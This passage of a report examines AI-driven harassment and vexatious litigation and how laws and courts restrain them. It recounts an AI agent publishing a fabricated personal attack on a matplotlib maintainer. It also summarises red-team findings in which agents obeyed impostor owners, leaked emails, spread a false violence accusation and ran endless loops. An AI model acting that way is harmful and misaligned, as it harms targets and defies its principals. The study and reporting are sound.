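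If fourteen residents had each sent one request instead, the council could consider refusing them as a campaign. It would need better evidence of coordination than similar phrasing, because several neighbours may well have noticed that the clerk's friend got a plot.

Refusing the fourteenth request as vexatious doesn't end the clerk's work. She has to write a refusal notice, and if the resident complains to the ICO, she must explain how she dealt with the previous thirteen. Under the Freedom of Information Act, she doesn't have to write another notice for each later vexatious request if it would be unreasonable to expect one. But the fifteenth request might be a fair question about next year's allotment rents, which she might have to answer. She therefore has to read everything the resident's AI agent sends, for as long as the resident leaves it running.

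## Repeated messages, calls and contributions aimed at one person

The parish clerk has to read the resident's letters because reading them is her job. A private person has no legal duty to open an email or answer an unknown number, but like the catering partner, she often can't safely ignore a message, because one in fifty may come from her child's school or contain a threat she should take to the police.

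Nearly all of her cost is then c, the cost of sorting each item. Suppose an agent emails her every half hour and she needs a minute to open and judge each email. She would spend more than five and a half hours a week on 336 emails. Blocking the address would save her nearly all of that time until the agent switched addresses, but she can't safely block someone she shares custody with.

Other harms hardly depend on the number of messages. If the sender publishes something false about the target, she may spend days correcting it. A single message can leave her wondering who sent it and whether that person knows where she lives. The women in Douglas's study had the same fear.

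Volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and help to improve, have a similar sorting problem. They can refuse a stranger's code, but they have to read it to find out whether it is any good. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, said in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026) that the number of poor contributions had grown several times over. Most still came from people using AI tools, so the growth was largely due to many separate senders. But one came from an AI agent that attacked him personally after he rejected its contribution.

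### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib accepts new code only if a person who understands it is involved in the contribution. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), the account was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for work suited to newcomers. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, files and messaging accounts. Shambaugh closed the request, a step he considered routine.

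The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says it had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised and continued to offer code to other projects.

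Shambaugh spent hours that day writing his own account, hoping to publish it before the accusations spread. Then the news site Ars Technica ran a story containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and he had to ask for a correction. Someone who couldn't tell that the accusations came from an agent would have had reason to be afraid, but Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. In a later post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that he had already recognised the author as an agent, so he did not take the 1,100-word rant as a sign that an obsessive person might want to hurt him.

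This attack was brief, so it doesn't show what months of messages would do to someone. But the sender spent almost nothing while the target lost hours, and there was no judge or clerk to stop it.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later, and Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog, reproduces much of the account. The operator called the project a social experiment and had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it often. When the agent reported comments on its contributions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

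The agent's instructions were also fairly mild. A personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

He estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without its operator's direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an AI. His main evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. It also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them, in a style unlike the operator's misspelled prose.

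The 59 hours show that nobody steered the agent the whole time, but Shambaugh told Weiss that the attack took only an hour or two, and someone could have been giving instructions then. The speed of the writing proves that software wrote the posts, but a person could still have asked for them. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. Only the operator could supply the full logs, and the operator has a reason to play down any involvement.

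Even if the operator's denial is true, it is unclear where the combative lines came from. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh thinks these distinctions matter little to the rest of us, since personal attacks take little effort either way. They do matter legally, because some harassment offences require proof of intent.

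### Persistence that nobody intended

An agent can pester someone even when nobody bears that person a grudge. It needs a goal that depends on another person's answer, a schedule that keeps restarting it, and no rule about when to give up. By default, OpenClaw starts an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. If the checklist includes getting an editor to reply to a proposal, the agent writes again each time it finds no reply, up to 48 times a day. A person would take silence as a refusal after two or three attempts, but the agent has no instruction to do so.

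An explicit refusal may not stop the agent either, because it starts each session with little information beyond what is in its files. If the editor declines by phone and the agent records only what arrives by email, it will treat the request as still open the next time it runs.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of repeated messaging. The team set up OpenClaw agents, some running on Claude Opus and others on Kimi K2.5, on separate virtual machines that ran around the clock. The agents had email accounts, access to Discord and lasting memory. Before the main test, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, the team told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It repeatedly answered emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The team took several days to get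 the instruction right, and finally fixed the problem by letting the agent answer only unread messages.

In one of the study's eleven main case studies, the researchers deliberately provoked loops. They first asked an agent to watch its files until they stopped changing, and it finished after a few minutes. When they asked it to keep a timestamp up to date and check it, the agent started two background programs with no end point and reported that the setup was complete. In the longest test, two agents told to respond to each other's messages kept going for about an hour before shutting down the scheduled jobs behind the exchange. One had also created a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

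These tests grew out of a false alarm. The team had seen two agents apparently replying to each other without end, and their owner panicked and took one down. But a person had been prompting them every few messages. An outsider who sees only the messages can easily make the same mistake, which is a reason for caution in the Shambaugh case too.

In another case study, a researcher pressed an agent to make amends for naming him in a public post. The agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept answering whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to filter messages or stop itself from processing them.

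Targets can also be overwhelmed when an agent manages their inbox. One researcher, who did not own the agents, asked two of them to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. She had used few resources, and the agents had not warned their owner that storage was filling up.

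These cases show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The agents usually waited for instructions instead of acting on their own, so a runaway campaign probably needs a particular kind of setup. The study used models from early 2026. Later ones may be better at recognising a refusal, but they can also work for longer before anyone checks on them.

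Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists of scattered reports. The blogger behind AI Weirdness, which covers machine learning, describes receiving six emails from an AI agent within a minute, and calls this "getting off lightly" compared with what Shambaugh experienced. At a minute each, the emails would take six minutes to read.

The security writer Bruce Schneier received two emails from AI agents in September 2026. In one, which he quotes in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the agent said its operator had given it a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. The agent listed three rules, on using the operator's identity, forging documents and pretending to be human. None limited how many strangers it could write to or how often. It also had a metered budget for using its AI model, which would eventually have stopped it, though only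 to save the operator money.

### Persistence that somebody intended

The sender in a deliberate campaign may respond to a refusal by changing the wording, switching from email to phone, or opening a new account after the target blocks the old one. An agent that persists without its operator intending it can look much the same at first. The target's best test is to send one clear refusal and see what happens, because a careless operator who reads it will probably stop the agent. But if the sender wants a reaction, the refusal gives him one and confirms that he has found a working address.

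Senders don't need to own the agents they use. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look obviously harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. In a later test, a researcher posing as an agent's owner told it that a man, whose name was invented, was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone it could. The agent emailed its whole contact list and more. A real target would have traced the accusation to the owner, who knew nothing about it.

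The agents did refuse some requests. One would not forge the sender's address on an email, even after a researcher insisted the exercise was harmless. That refusal would somewhat hinder a sender who needed a new identity every day, although he could open ordinary accounts instead.

There is little firm evidence of agents running long campaigns against one person. In November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) asked online whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment, and said he expected both unintended and directed cases to become more common. A commenter on Shambaugh's site said she had deleted a social media page after a stalker set 300 bots on her. Nobody has confirmed her account, and the bots may have been simple scripts.

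Criminal cases so far show AI in a supporting role. James Florence, a Massachusetts man, pleaded guilty to federal cyberstalking charges in 2025. He had created chatbots that posed as a university professor and gave strangers her address, so other people did some of the harassing. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh announced charges against Brett Dadig for stalking more than ten women. They allege he said ChatGPT encouraged him to continue the podcast in which he talked about the women. Neither man is known to have used an agent that contacted women on its own.

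### Rules that count calls

A US federal rule that took effect in November 2021 already limits how often debt collectors can call. It presumes that a collector is harassing someone if it calls more than seven times in seven days about the same debt, or calls again within seven days of speaking to the person about it. It presumes the opposite if the collector stays within those limits, and either side can rebut these presumptions. Six calls in one morning could still be harassment, for example, especially if the person had asked the collector to stop.

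An agent can't make more calls under this rule by rewording its message, because every call counts whatever the caller says. Using several phone numbers doesn't help either, since the limit applies to the collector rather than to each number. Emails and texts fall outside the numerical limit, but the collector must include an easy way to opt out of them, stop using a channel if the person asks, and stop nearly all contact if she asks in writing. The rule would be a good model for other senders, but it covers mainly firms that collect debts for others, so the former catering partner can call forty times a week without breaking it.

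US robocall law covers private individuals. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed to them, with exceptions such as emergencies. A single call is enough to violate the law. The recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. At $500 each, forty calls would cost the sender $20,000, for a campaign that otherwise costs a few dollars.

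In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling became less secure in 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that courts hearing robocall lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) predicts that callers will challenge the ruling, perhaps by arguing that a voice modelled on a real person is not artificial. That argument seems weak, since the person never spoke the words. But courts have started to depart from the FCC on other points. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected its requirement that people consent to telemarketing robocalls in writing, as Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026) explains.

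The consent rule also faces political pressure. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the limits on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The request implies that the limits still covered AI voices.

A sender can avoid much of this law by texting instead of calling. A federal court in California held that texts from a chatbot do not use an artificial voice, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported in 2022. The Act also restricts texts sent with an autodialer, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, which someone harassing one person doesn't need because they already have her number. Another part of the Act lets people on the national do-not-call list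 sue a company that makes more than one sales call to them in twelve months. In July 2026 one appeals court decided that texts are not "telephone calls" for such claims, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"* (2026).

A sender may also benefit from changing the subject. Gayed (2026) reports in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* that, under revised FCC rules that took effect on November 25, 2026, a caller may treat a request to stop one category of informational call as covering only that category. The caller may also choose one method as the only way to opt out. The change has a sensible purpose, since someone who stops payment reminders from her bank may still want its fraud alerts. Both consumer groups and banks supported it.

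But the FCC's draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), defined an informational robocall as any robocall that is not advertising or telemarketing. Read literally, that definition includes AI-voiced calls from a hostile former business partner. If she told his agent to stop calling about the equipment, he could claim that a call about the accounts was in a different category. A court might well reject such a transparent excuse, but she would have to sue him to find out.

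### Harassment laws

Stalking and harassment laws work better against a sender who keeps changing his approach, because they apply to his conduct as a whole. The US federal stalking statute covers email, social media and other electronic communication, and requires a course of conduct, meaning two or more acts that show "a continuity of purpose". A polite email, a phone call and a post from a new account can together meet that definition. The conduct must also put the victim in reasonable fear of serious harm, or be likely to cause her substantial emotional distress.

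The main obstacle for someone targeted by an agent is that prosecutors must prove the defendant meant to harass, intimidate or otherwise harm the victim. Someone who told an agent to win business and then forgot about it did not mean to do any of these things, however many messages it sent. Ignoring the victim's complaints and leaving the agent running would be evidence against him, but he could still say he had only been careless.

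The Supreme Court considered a lower standard in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Colorado convicted him of stalking without having to prove that he understood how his messages would affect her. The Court ruled that when a state prosecutes messages as threats, it must show at least recklessness, meaning the sender consciously ignored a substantial risk that they would seem threatening. An operator who never reads what his agent sends could argue he was unaware of any such risk, but that would be much harder to argue after the target had written to him.

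The law in England and Wales is stricter on careless senders. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, harassment of one person requires conduct on at least two occasions. The Act covers someone who "ought to know" that the conduct amounts to harassment, and a victim can sue as well as go to the police.

Lisa Ferguson, a former British Gas customer, said she owed the company nothing. It kept sending her bills and letters threatening to cut off her gas and report her to credit agencies, even after she complained. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. In 2009 the English Court of Appeal rejected that argument and allowed her harassment claim to proceed, noting that people program computers and decide what goes into them. The court did not decide whether the letters were harassment, but its reasoning would apply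 readily to an operator who lets an AI agent ignore refusals.

Legal action against published attacks is harder, at least in the United States. In 2011 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed stalking charges against a man who had posted thousands of Twitter messages about a Buddhist leader, many of them cruel, under various names. The judge held that the prosecution violated his right to free speech, partly because the leader could choose not to read the messages. Shambaugh would have had the same difficulty with a blog post about him. He also did not think the post was libellous, and told Weiss that its false parts were not seriously damaging.

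All these laws depend on identifying the sender. Proving a course of conduct requires showing that the accounts belong to one person, which takes longer when an agent opens a new account each day. Police can demand records from email and phone companies, but a private target usually has to file a lawsuit first. Shambaugh expected that finding the operator would have taken subpoenas to GitHub and then to Google. The operator had used a separate machine, separate accounts and models from several companies, so no single AI provider would have seen everything the agent did.

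## How courts restrain vexatious litigants

Courts have two advantages that Shambaugh lacked. Someone has to sign each filing, so the judge usually knows who is responsible for it, and the judge can punish that person for abusing the procedure.

Since 1896, England's High Court has been able to make persistent litigants get permission before suing again. Parliament passed the Act creating this power after Alexander Chaffers, a solicitor, brought numerous actions against prominent Victorians and didn't pay his opponents' costs when ordered to. Most judges still require permission only after milder remedies, such as costs orders, have failed.

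### Warnings, struck filings and limits

The mildest response is a warning. Justice Griffin gave one in October 2026 in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, the British Columbia case in which a self-represented party had relied on AI. Mach reports that she identified no particular AI error in the submissions. She warned litigants in general that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who rely on AI for irrelevant arguments.

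If judges respond by explaining their rulings less, they will save time now but may lose some of it later. A sincere litigant who never learns why he lost is more likely to try again, and a judge who wants to restrict a persistent litigant needs a record of why that person's earlier filings failed.

A judge can also strike a filing, which removes it from the case. Striking it before the target's answer is due saves her the cost of answering. Alberta's Court of Appeal named striking and costs orders among the sanctions for ignoring its 2023 notice on AI, and it told self-represented litigants not to expect leniency, as Hamilton explains on the legal blog ABlawg. Florida adopted a statewide rule in June 2026. According to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026), judges there can sanction any signer, with or without a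 lawyer, whose filing doesn't match the certification that comes with the signature. The sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, and the judge must first give the signer notice and a chance to respond.

Limits on the length and number of filings restrict a litigant without requiring a judge to rule on each one. A judge usually needs both limits, since a litigant held to only one can write longer filings or file more often. Someone also has to enforce the limits. Federal rules generally cap the main brief in an appeal at 30 pages or about 13,000 words. According to Strom, the man who sued ICANN and Verisign over single-character internet addresses opened his appeal with a 456-page brief, made up mostly of motions he had already filed.

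Judges can also take away electronic filing. Many federal district courts let self-represented people file online only with permission, and if a judge withdraws it, the sender has to print each document and mail it or bring it to the courthouse. If that raised his cost from $5 to $20 a motion, forty motions would cost him $1,211 including the fee, and the target would still spend almost $15 for each dollar he spent. The extra step may matter more to someone who has left an agent running, because a person would have to handle every filing again. The drawback is that court staff have to scan the paper.

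### Making the sender pay

In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that he has checked its basis in law and fact and is not filing it to harass. A judge who finds a violation can give the signer instructions, make him pay a penalty to the court or, if the other side asked for the sanction, make him pay its legal fees. The sanction can be no greater than is needed to deter a repetition. A target who wants sanctions must send the signer her request and give him 21 days to withdraw the filing before she takes it to the judge. This procedure is sensible for one careless motion, but a target who receives a new motion every three days could spend most of her time preparing such requests.

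Courts can also use other powers to shift legal costs onto a vexatious litigant. In *Zheng v. ICANN* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California did so under a statute against people who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously", her inherent power to punish bad faith, and a local rule. The plaintiff, Minjie Zheng, had asked for a default judgment before serving either defendant. He argued in at least thirteen submissions that he had in effect served Verisign, though the judge had repeatedly rejected this. He cited dozens of cases that she couldn't find, some of which he attributed to her own court, and he kept citing fabricated cases after her dismissal order pointed out the problem. She wrote that she found bad faith because he repeated his mistakes after her warnings, not because of any single procedural mistake.

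Verisign asked for $212,704.20 for 184.2 hours of work on five filings, including 108.3 hours on the request for fees. Its lawyers charged up to $1,714.50 an hour. The judge allowed between $900 and $1,250, then cut the hours by a quarter because she thought them excessive, which left $132,258.75. She halved that to $66,129.38, or 31 percent of the request, because Zheng had no lawyer and a six-figure award would very likely be more than he could pay. Verisign's full costs were higher than its request because it had not asked for the cost of answering Zheng's arguments the first time.

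At that rate, the catering partner would recover about $5,600 of her $18,000. Fee shifting would also deter the sender less than full recovery would, because a 5 percent chance of paying $5,600 adds only $280 to his expected cost, compared with $900 for a 5 percent chance of paying the full $18,000.

Sanctions are rare, and most are much smaller. Judges had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants in US cases involving AI between mid-2023 and March 2026, Strom reports, citing researcher Damien Charlotin's database. More than half of the fines had come since December, and Zheng's was the largest. People without lawyers brought about 39,000 federal civil cases in fiscal 2025 alone. The database covers only cases in which a court found AI misuse, so it excludes fines for other kinds of abuse. In *Zou v. Miracon Development Inc*, reported by Canadian Lawyer, the sanction was $200. The plaintiffs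 had cited invented cases, but they had also proved that a builder's excavation made their land slip and their fence collapse, so a large penalty would have punished people with a good claim.

Some senders can't pay anything. In *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, defence lawyers Mohamed and Curran (2026) argue that an order against such a person can still be worth seeking, because it may deter him and gives context to the next judge he appears before. That is reasonable, but the order helps future targets more than the one who pays to seek it.

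Security for costs solves the problem of collecting from a losing plaintiff by requiring the money up front. In California, a defendant can ask the judge to order a vexatious plaintiff to deposit money toward her expenses. She must show that he meets the legal definition of a vexatious litigant and has no reasonable probability of winning. If he doesn't pay, the judge dismisses the case. The order therefore ends a poor plaintiff's case, which is why the law requires the judge to consider his chances of winning as well as his litigation history.

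### The federal test for pre-filing orders

The strictest usual remedy is the pre-filing order. Federal judges issue these orders under the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. The leading ruling in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, is Hug (1990), in *De Long v. Hennessey*. Steven De Long had spent a few days in jail for violating an order to stop harassing two employees of a mental health service. After his release he filed three petitions challenging the imprisonment, and lost. The trial judge then barred him from filing "any further action or papers" without permission.

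The appeals court cancelled that order because the judge had met none of four requirements:

1. The judge must notify the person and give him a chance to oppose the order before it takes effect.
2. The judge must compile a record that an appeals court can review, including a list of the cases and motions that led to the order.
3. The judge must find that the filings are frivolous or harassing.
4. The order must be narrow enough to "closely fit the specific vice encountered".

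The hardest finding to make is that the filings are frivolous or harassing. To find them frivolous, the judge must consider their number and content and conclude that they are both numerous and without merit. Frequent suits or frequent losses alone are not enough. On harassment, Hug warned judges not to infer intent merely because someone has filed the same type of action several times.

The Ninth Circuit applied the test to a more complicated dispute in *Ringgold-Lockhart v. County of Los Angeles* (Berzon, 2014). A probate court had removed Nina Ringgold, a lawyer, as a trustee of a family trust. She fought the removal in the state courts, which declared her a vexatious litigant, and then brought two federal suits. The federal judge ordered her and her son, who had joined her, to get permission before filing anything related to the trust or to the administration of state courts.

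Berzon wrote that a pre-filing order should be a last resort and set out five factors for deciding whether to make one: the person's history of litigation, their motive, whether they have a lawyer, whether they have caused needless expense or burdened the court, and whether other sanctions would be enough. The trial judge had not considered other sanctions. His list of "baseless" motions included one he had granted, requests for more time that came with medical records, and Ringgold's answer to his proposal to restrict her. He had also counted the mother's state cases against the son, who had taken no part in them.

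The order's screening rule was also a problem because it let new suits through only if the judge thought them "meritorious". The law allows weak cases to proceed, and nobody can reliably judge the merits from a complaint. Berzon would have let the judge screen out only duplicative and frivolous suits. The trial judge then wrote a narrower order, and the Ninth Circuit (2016) upheld it, more than four years after the original order.

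### California and England

California's test relies more on counting. Under the *California Code of Civil Procedure § 391*, a vexatious litigant includes anyone who, in the past seven years and without a lawyer, has brought or maintained at least five cases outside small claims court that they lost or left pending for two years without good reason. The Daily Journal's *Handling vexatious litigants* stresses that this count is strict, so four losses don't qualify, and neither do five if one is too old or a lawyer handled it.

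The definition also covers someone without a lawyer who repeatedly tries to reopen a case he has lost, or who repeatedly files meritless motions or uses other frivolous tactics within one case. A judge can require a vexatious litigant to get permission before filing a new suit without a lawyer in any California court. The presiding judge is supposed to give permission only if the suit appears to have merit and is not meant to harass or delay. This test is close to the screening rule that Berzon rejected for federal courts. The Ninth Circuit (2012) cancelled a federal order, holding that meeting California's definition is not enough to justify one.

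Courts in England and Wales can make increasingly broad civil restraint orders against people whose applications are "totally without merit", meaning bound to fail. A judge who dismisses such an application must record in the order that it was totally without merit and consider whether to restrain the person who made it. The record therefore builds up as the case goes on, whereas an American judge has to assemble it afterwards.

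| Order | What can lead to it | What then needs permission | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Two or more applications totally without merit in one case | Further applications in that case | The life of the case |
| Extended | Persistently vexatious behaviour | Claims and applications connected with the same dispute | Three years |
| General | Persistence that an extended order would not stop | All claims and applications in the courts named | Three years |

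Any judge can make a limited order, but only certain senior judges can make the others. A version of the 1896 remedy remains available above these orders. If the Attorney General applies, the High Court can restrict someone who has sued "habitually and persistently and without any reasonable ground".

### Forty motions in one case

Suppose the former caterer has filed forty AI-drafted motions in his federal case in less than four months, and his former partner asks the judge for a pre-filing order.

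The judge has to give a litigant notice before restraining him. Ringgold had two weeks to respond to the proposed order, which is enough time to file about five more motions at a rate of eleven a month.

The judge then lists all forty motions with her ruling on each. Suppose she granted three, seven asked for more time or a schedule change, and ten failed but raised a fair point. None of these twenty belongs on a list of abusive filings. The other twenty repeated an argument about the equipment's value that she had already rejected. She cannot sort the motions by whether AI was used, because software drafted all forty.

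The former caterer's twenty repetitive motions may well be frivolous, but he has filed only one lawsuit. The rulings that Berzon cited as examples of an inordinate number involved thirty-five lawsuits, more than fifty, about four hundred, and between six and seven hundred. Harassment is also hard to establish, because his motions are courteous and he may believe that the judge has misunderstood the invoices. A message telling a friend that he meant to bankrupt his former partner would be strong evidence of intent, but the number of motions alone would not.

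Under Berzon's five factors, he has no history of other suits, and his motive is uncertain. He has no lawyer, and courts are more cautious about restricting people without one. He has clearly caused needless expense, since even if only half of her answers dealt with the repeated argument, that half cost the target $9,000. The last factor, whether a milder measure would be enough, probably decides the matter, because the judge has not tried one. Berzon wrote that an order based on motions in just one or two cases would be "extremely unusual", since judges have other ways to control a person's behaviour within a case, but she did not rule it out.

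So a judge who barred him from filing new lawsuits on other subjects would almost certainly be reversed on appeal. She could probably require him to request permission in one page before filing another motion in this case, strike repetitive filings before the other side had to read them, and make him pay the other side's costs of answering arguments she had already rejected. If he kept going after the case ended, she could order him to get permission before suing again over the equipment.

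An English judge could have made a limited order much sooner, perhaps in the first month, after marking two of the applications as totally without merit. In a California court, twenty frivolous motions might make him a vexatious litigant, although courts there have usually required dozens. Being declared one would not help his former partner much. To make him post security, she would have to show that he has no reasonable probability of winning, and she couldn't, because he may have a decent claim to some of the $80,000. A California pre-filing order generally covers new lawsuits, not further motions in an ordinary civil case.

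The federal and California rules arose to deal with people who start many lawsuits. AI makes it just as easy to file many documents in one lawsuit, and the English limited order fits that situation best.

### Former partners

Washington State has a law for the situation Douglas's interviewees described. The legislature found that people who abuse their partners often misuse court proceedings to control, harass or impoverish them. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 26.51.020*, litigation is abusive only if the two people are or were intimate partners and a court has already found that the filer committed domestic violence against the other person. The filer's main purpose must be to harass or intimidate the other person or to maintain contact with them. The litigation must also lack a basis in law or in fact, or raise an issue that the filer has already lost elsewhere.

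Washington's law on abusive litigation covers subpoenas, written questions and requests for documents as well as lawsuits and motions, according to *What is the definition of abusive litigation in Washington?* from WomensLaw, a legal information site for survivors of abuse. A judge who finds abusive litigation must dismiss it or otherwise dispose of it, order the person responsible to pay the target's costs and legal fees, and require him to get permission for new filings against her for four to six years. The target can ask for the order when she answers a filing, at any time during an open case, or by a separate request within five years of receiving a protection order, even if the protection order has expired, according to WomensLaw's *Order restricting abusive litigation*.

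Requiring an earlier finding of violence protects a woman who has good reason to return to court often, because her former partner can't use the law against her just because she has filed many times. But it excludes women who never obtained such a finding. It could also work against some of the women in Wangmann's research who agreed to protection orders against both parties, if those orders included findings that both had been violent.

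California took a similar step in 2022. Its courts can now declare a person under a domestic violence restraining order a vexatious litigant after a single meritless case against the person the order protects, if the case harassed or intimidated that person. Neither state's law would help the catering partner, whose dispute was only about business.

### Recent orders in Florida and Alaska

The Florida order is the clearest example so far of a court restricting someone partly over AI-written filings. On November 18, 2026, the state's Fourth District Court of Appeal prohibited Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction, from filing in his case without a lawyer, and told the clerk to reject anything from him that a Florida lawyer in good standing had not signed. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that Jones had filed more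 than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them generated with AI. The judges wrote that "abusive AI filing poses a serious threat" to the administration of justice.

In the Ninth Circuit, a vexatious litigant order based on filings in one case would be hard to defend. Florida's judges use an inherent power to protect their own time, and they have applied it to other people. In 2026 the Florida Supreme Court sanctioned a man for a long series of frivolous petitions after asking him to explain why it shouldn't. *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), another Florida ruling, cites a May decision in which the Fourth District barred a self-represented litigant partly because the filings contained AI hallucinations.

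Requiring a lawyer's signature saves judges from reading requests for permission, because a lawyer who signs nonsense risks discipline. But the litigant then needs money, or a lawyer willing to work for free, even to bring a good claim. Jones at least has legal training and could recognise a good claim. For most people, it is fairer to have a judge read requests for permission.

Sharon Gleason, a federal judge in Alaska, proposed a pre-filing order on August 28, 2026, against a woman who had filed 71 cases in a year. The woman filed 63 of them between September 9 and November 14, 2025, nearly one a day, and another judge dismissed 60 of those at screening. In June and July 2026 she asked the court more than 60 times to reopen closed cases, and every request failed. Alaska News' *Federal judge moves to restrict filings by plaintiff who brought 71 lawsuits* (2026) does not mention AI.

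Many of her suits named the Air Force, which she accused of harassing her with stolen military technology. Others named people legally immune from such suits, including the judge who had dismissed her earlier cases. Gleason wrote that the court had repeatedly explained why the claims could not go forward, and found the filings both frivolous and harassing. The finding of frivolousness looks secure, but the finding of harassment is more debatable because it rests on her repeatedly suing people she can't sue, which someone who sincerely believes in a conspiracy would also do.

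The proposed order would cover every new case, motion or document she submits to Alaska's federal court, which could be a weakness on appeal. The Ninth Circuit cancelled an order against another woman only because it covered any complaint she might file in the district without a lawyer. Gleason can answer that this plaintiff has sued so many different defendants that a narrower order would miss much of what she files. Gleason gave the plaintiff 30 days to object, and Alaska News reported no final order when that period had passed.

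### How well the orders work

Under all these tests, judges consider a person's whole record, so they can recognise a campaign even when each document is polite, well formatted and would not look abusive alone.

Court restrictions also depend on what the person did, however he wrote the documents. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the same Florida court criticised a family lawyer for "AI slop", and that she denied using AI in her filings. The judges also called her motion legally insufficient, frivolous and late, and those faults don't depend on whether she used AI. A Nova Scotia judge took this approach in August when she dismissed a father's appeal over parenting time and child support. He had submitted AI-generated transcripts, lied about who prepared them, and then blamed the AI. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented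 litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) quotes the judge as writing that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool". Florida's judges come closer to treating AI itself as the offence when they write of "abusive AI filing", and that could make them harsher on sincere people who use AI to write their filings.

Pre-filing orders also allow good claims to proceed, and judges have to preserve that access. The Ninth Circuit (2007) held that refusing an appeal, even from someone already under such an order, restricts access to the courts and needs its own justification.

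But the remedies come late. Jones had been filing for about 19 months before the appeal court stopped him. The Alaska plaintiff's burst of 63 cases had ended more than nine months before Gleason proposed her order. The Alaska delay probably did the defendants little harm, since screening ended most of the cases before they had to respond. In an ordinary lawsuit between two people, the target would have had to pay to respond throughout that time.

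An order also binds only the person it names, usually in one court or one state. Ringgold went to federal court after California's courts had restricted her. Orders in North Dakota and Idaho can cover all of the state's courts, but none apply outside the state. The Idaho District Court's *Prefiling Order* (2026), issued against one woman in April, applies only to new suits, while a man on North Dakota Courts' *Roster of Vexatious Litigants* (2026) needs permission to file new documents even in existing cases. Zheng's wife and one of the people he said he had recruited have since brought similar suits. An order against Zheng wouldn't restrain them, and after *Ringgold-Lockhart* a judge couldn't restrict them for what he had done.

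Judges do much of the work of protecting people from vexatious litigants. They must compile the record, hear the objections, write an order that survives appeal, and read every later request for permission to file. An AI agent can draft such a request as easily as a motion. English courts can reduce this work by taking away the right to appeal from someone who keeps making hopeless requests, but a judge must still read each request.

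There appears to be no study that counts people's filings before and after an order, or that checks whether they move to another court. Published lists of restricted litigants don't show whether the orders worked. California's list has several thousand names, Scotland's had thirteen in December 2024, and the Australian state of Victoria restricted 21 people between 1930 and 2019. Differences that large probably have more to do with each place's rules than with how its people behave.

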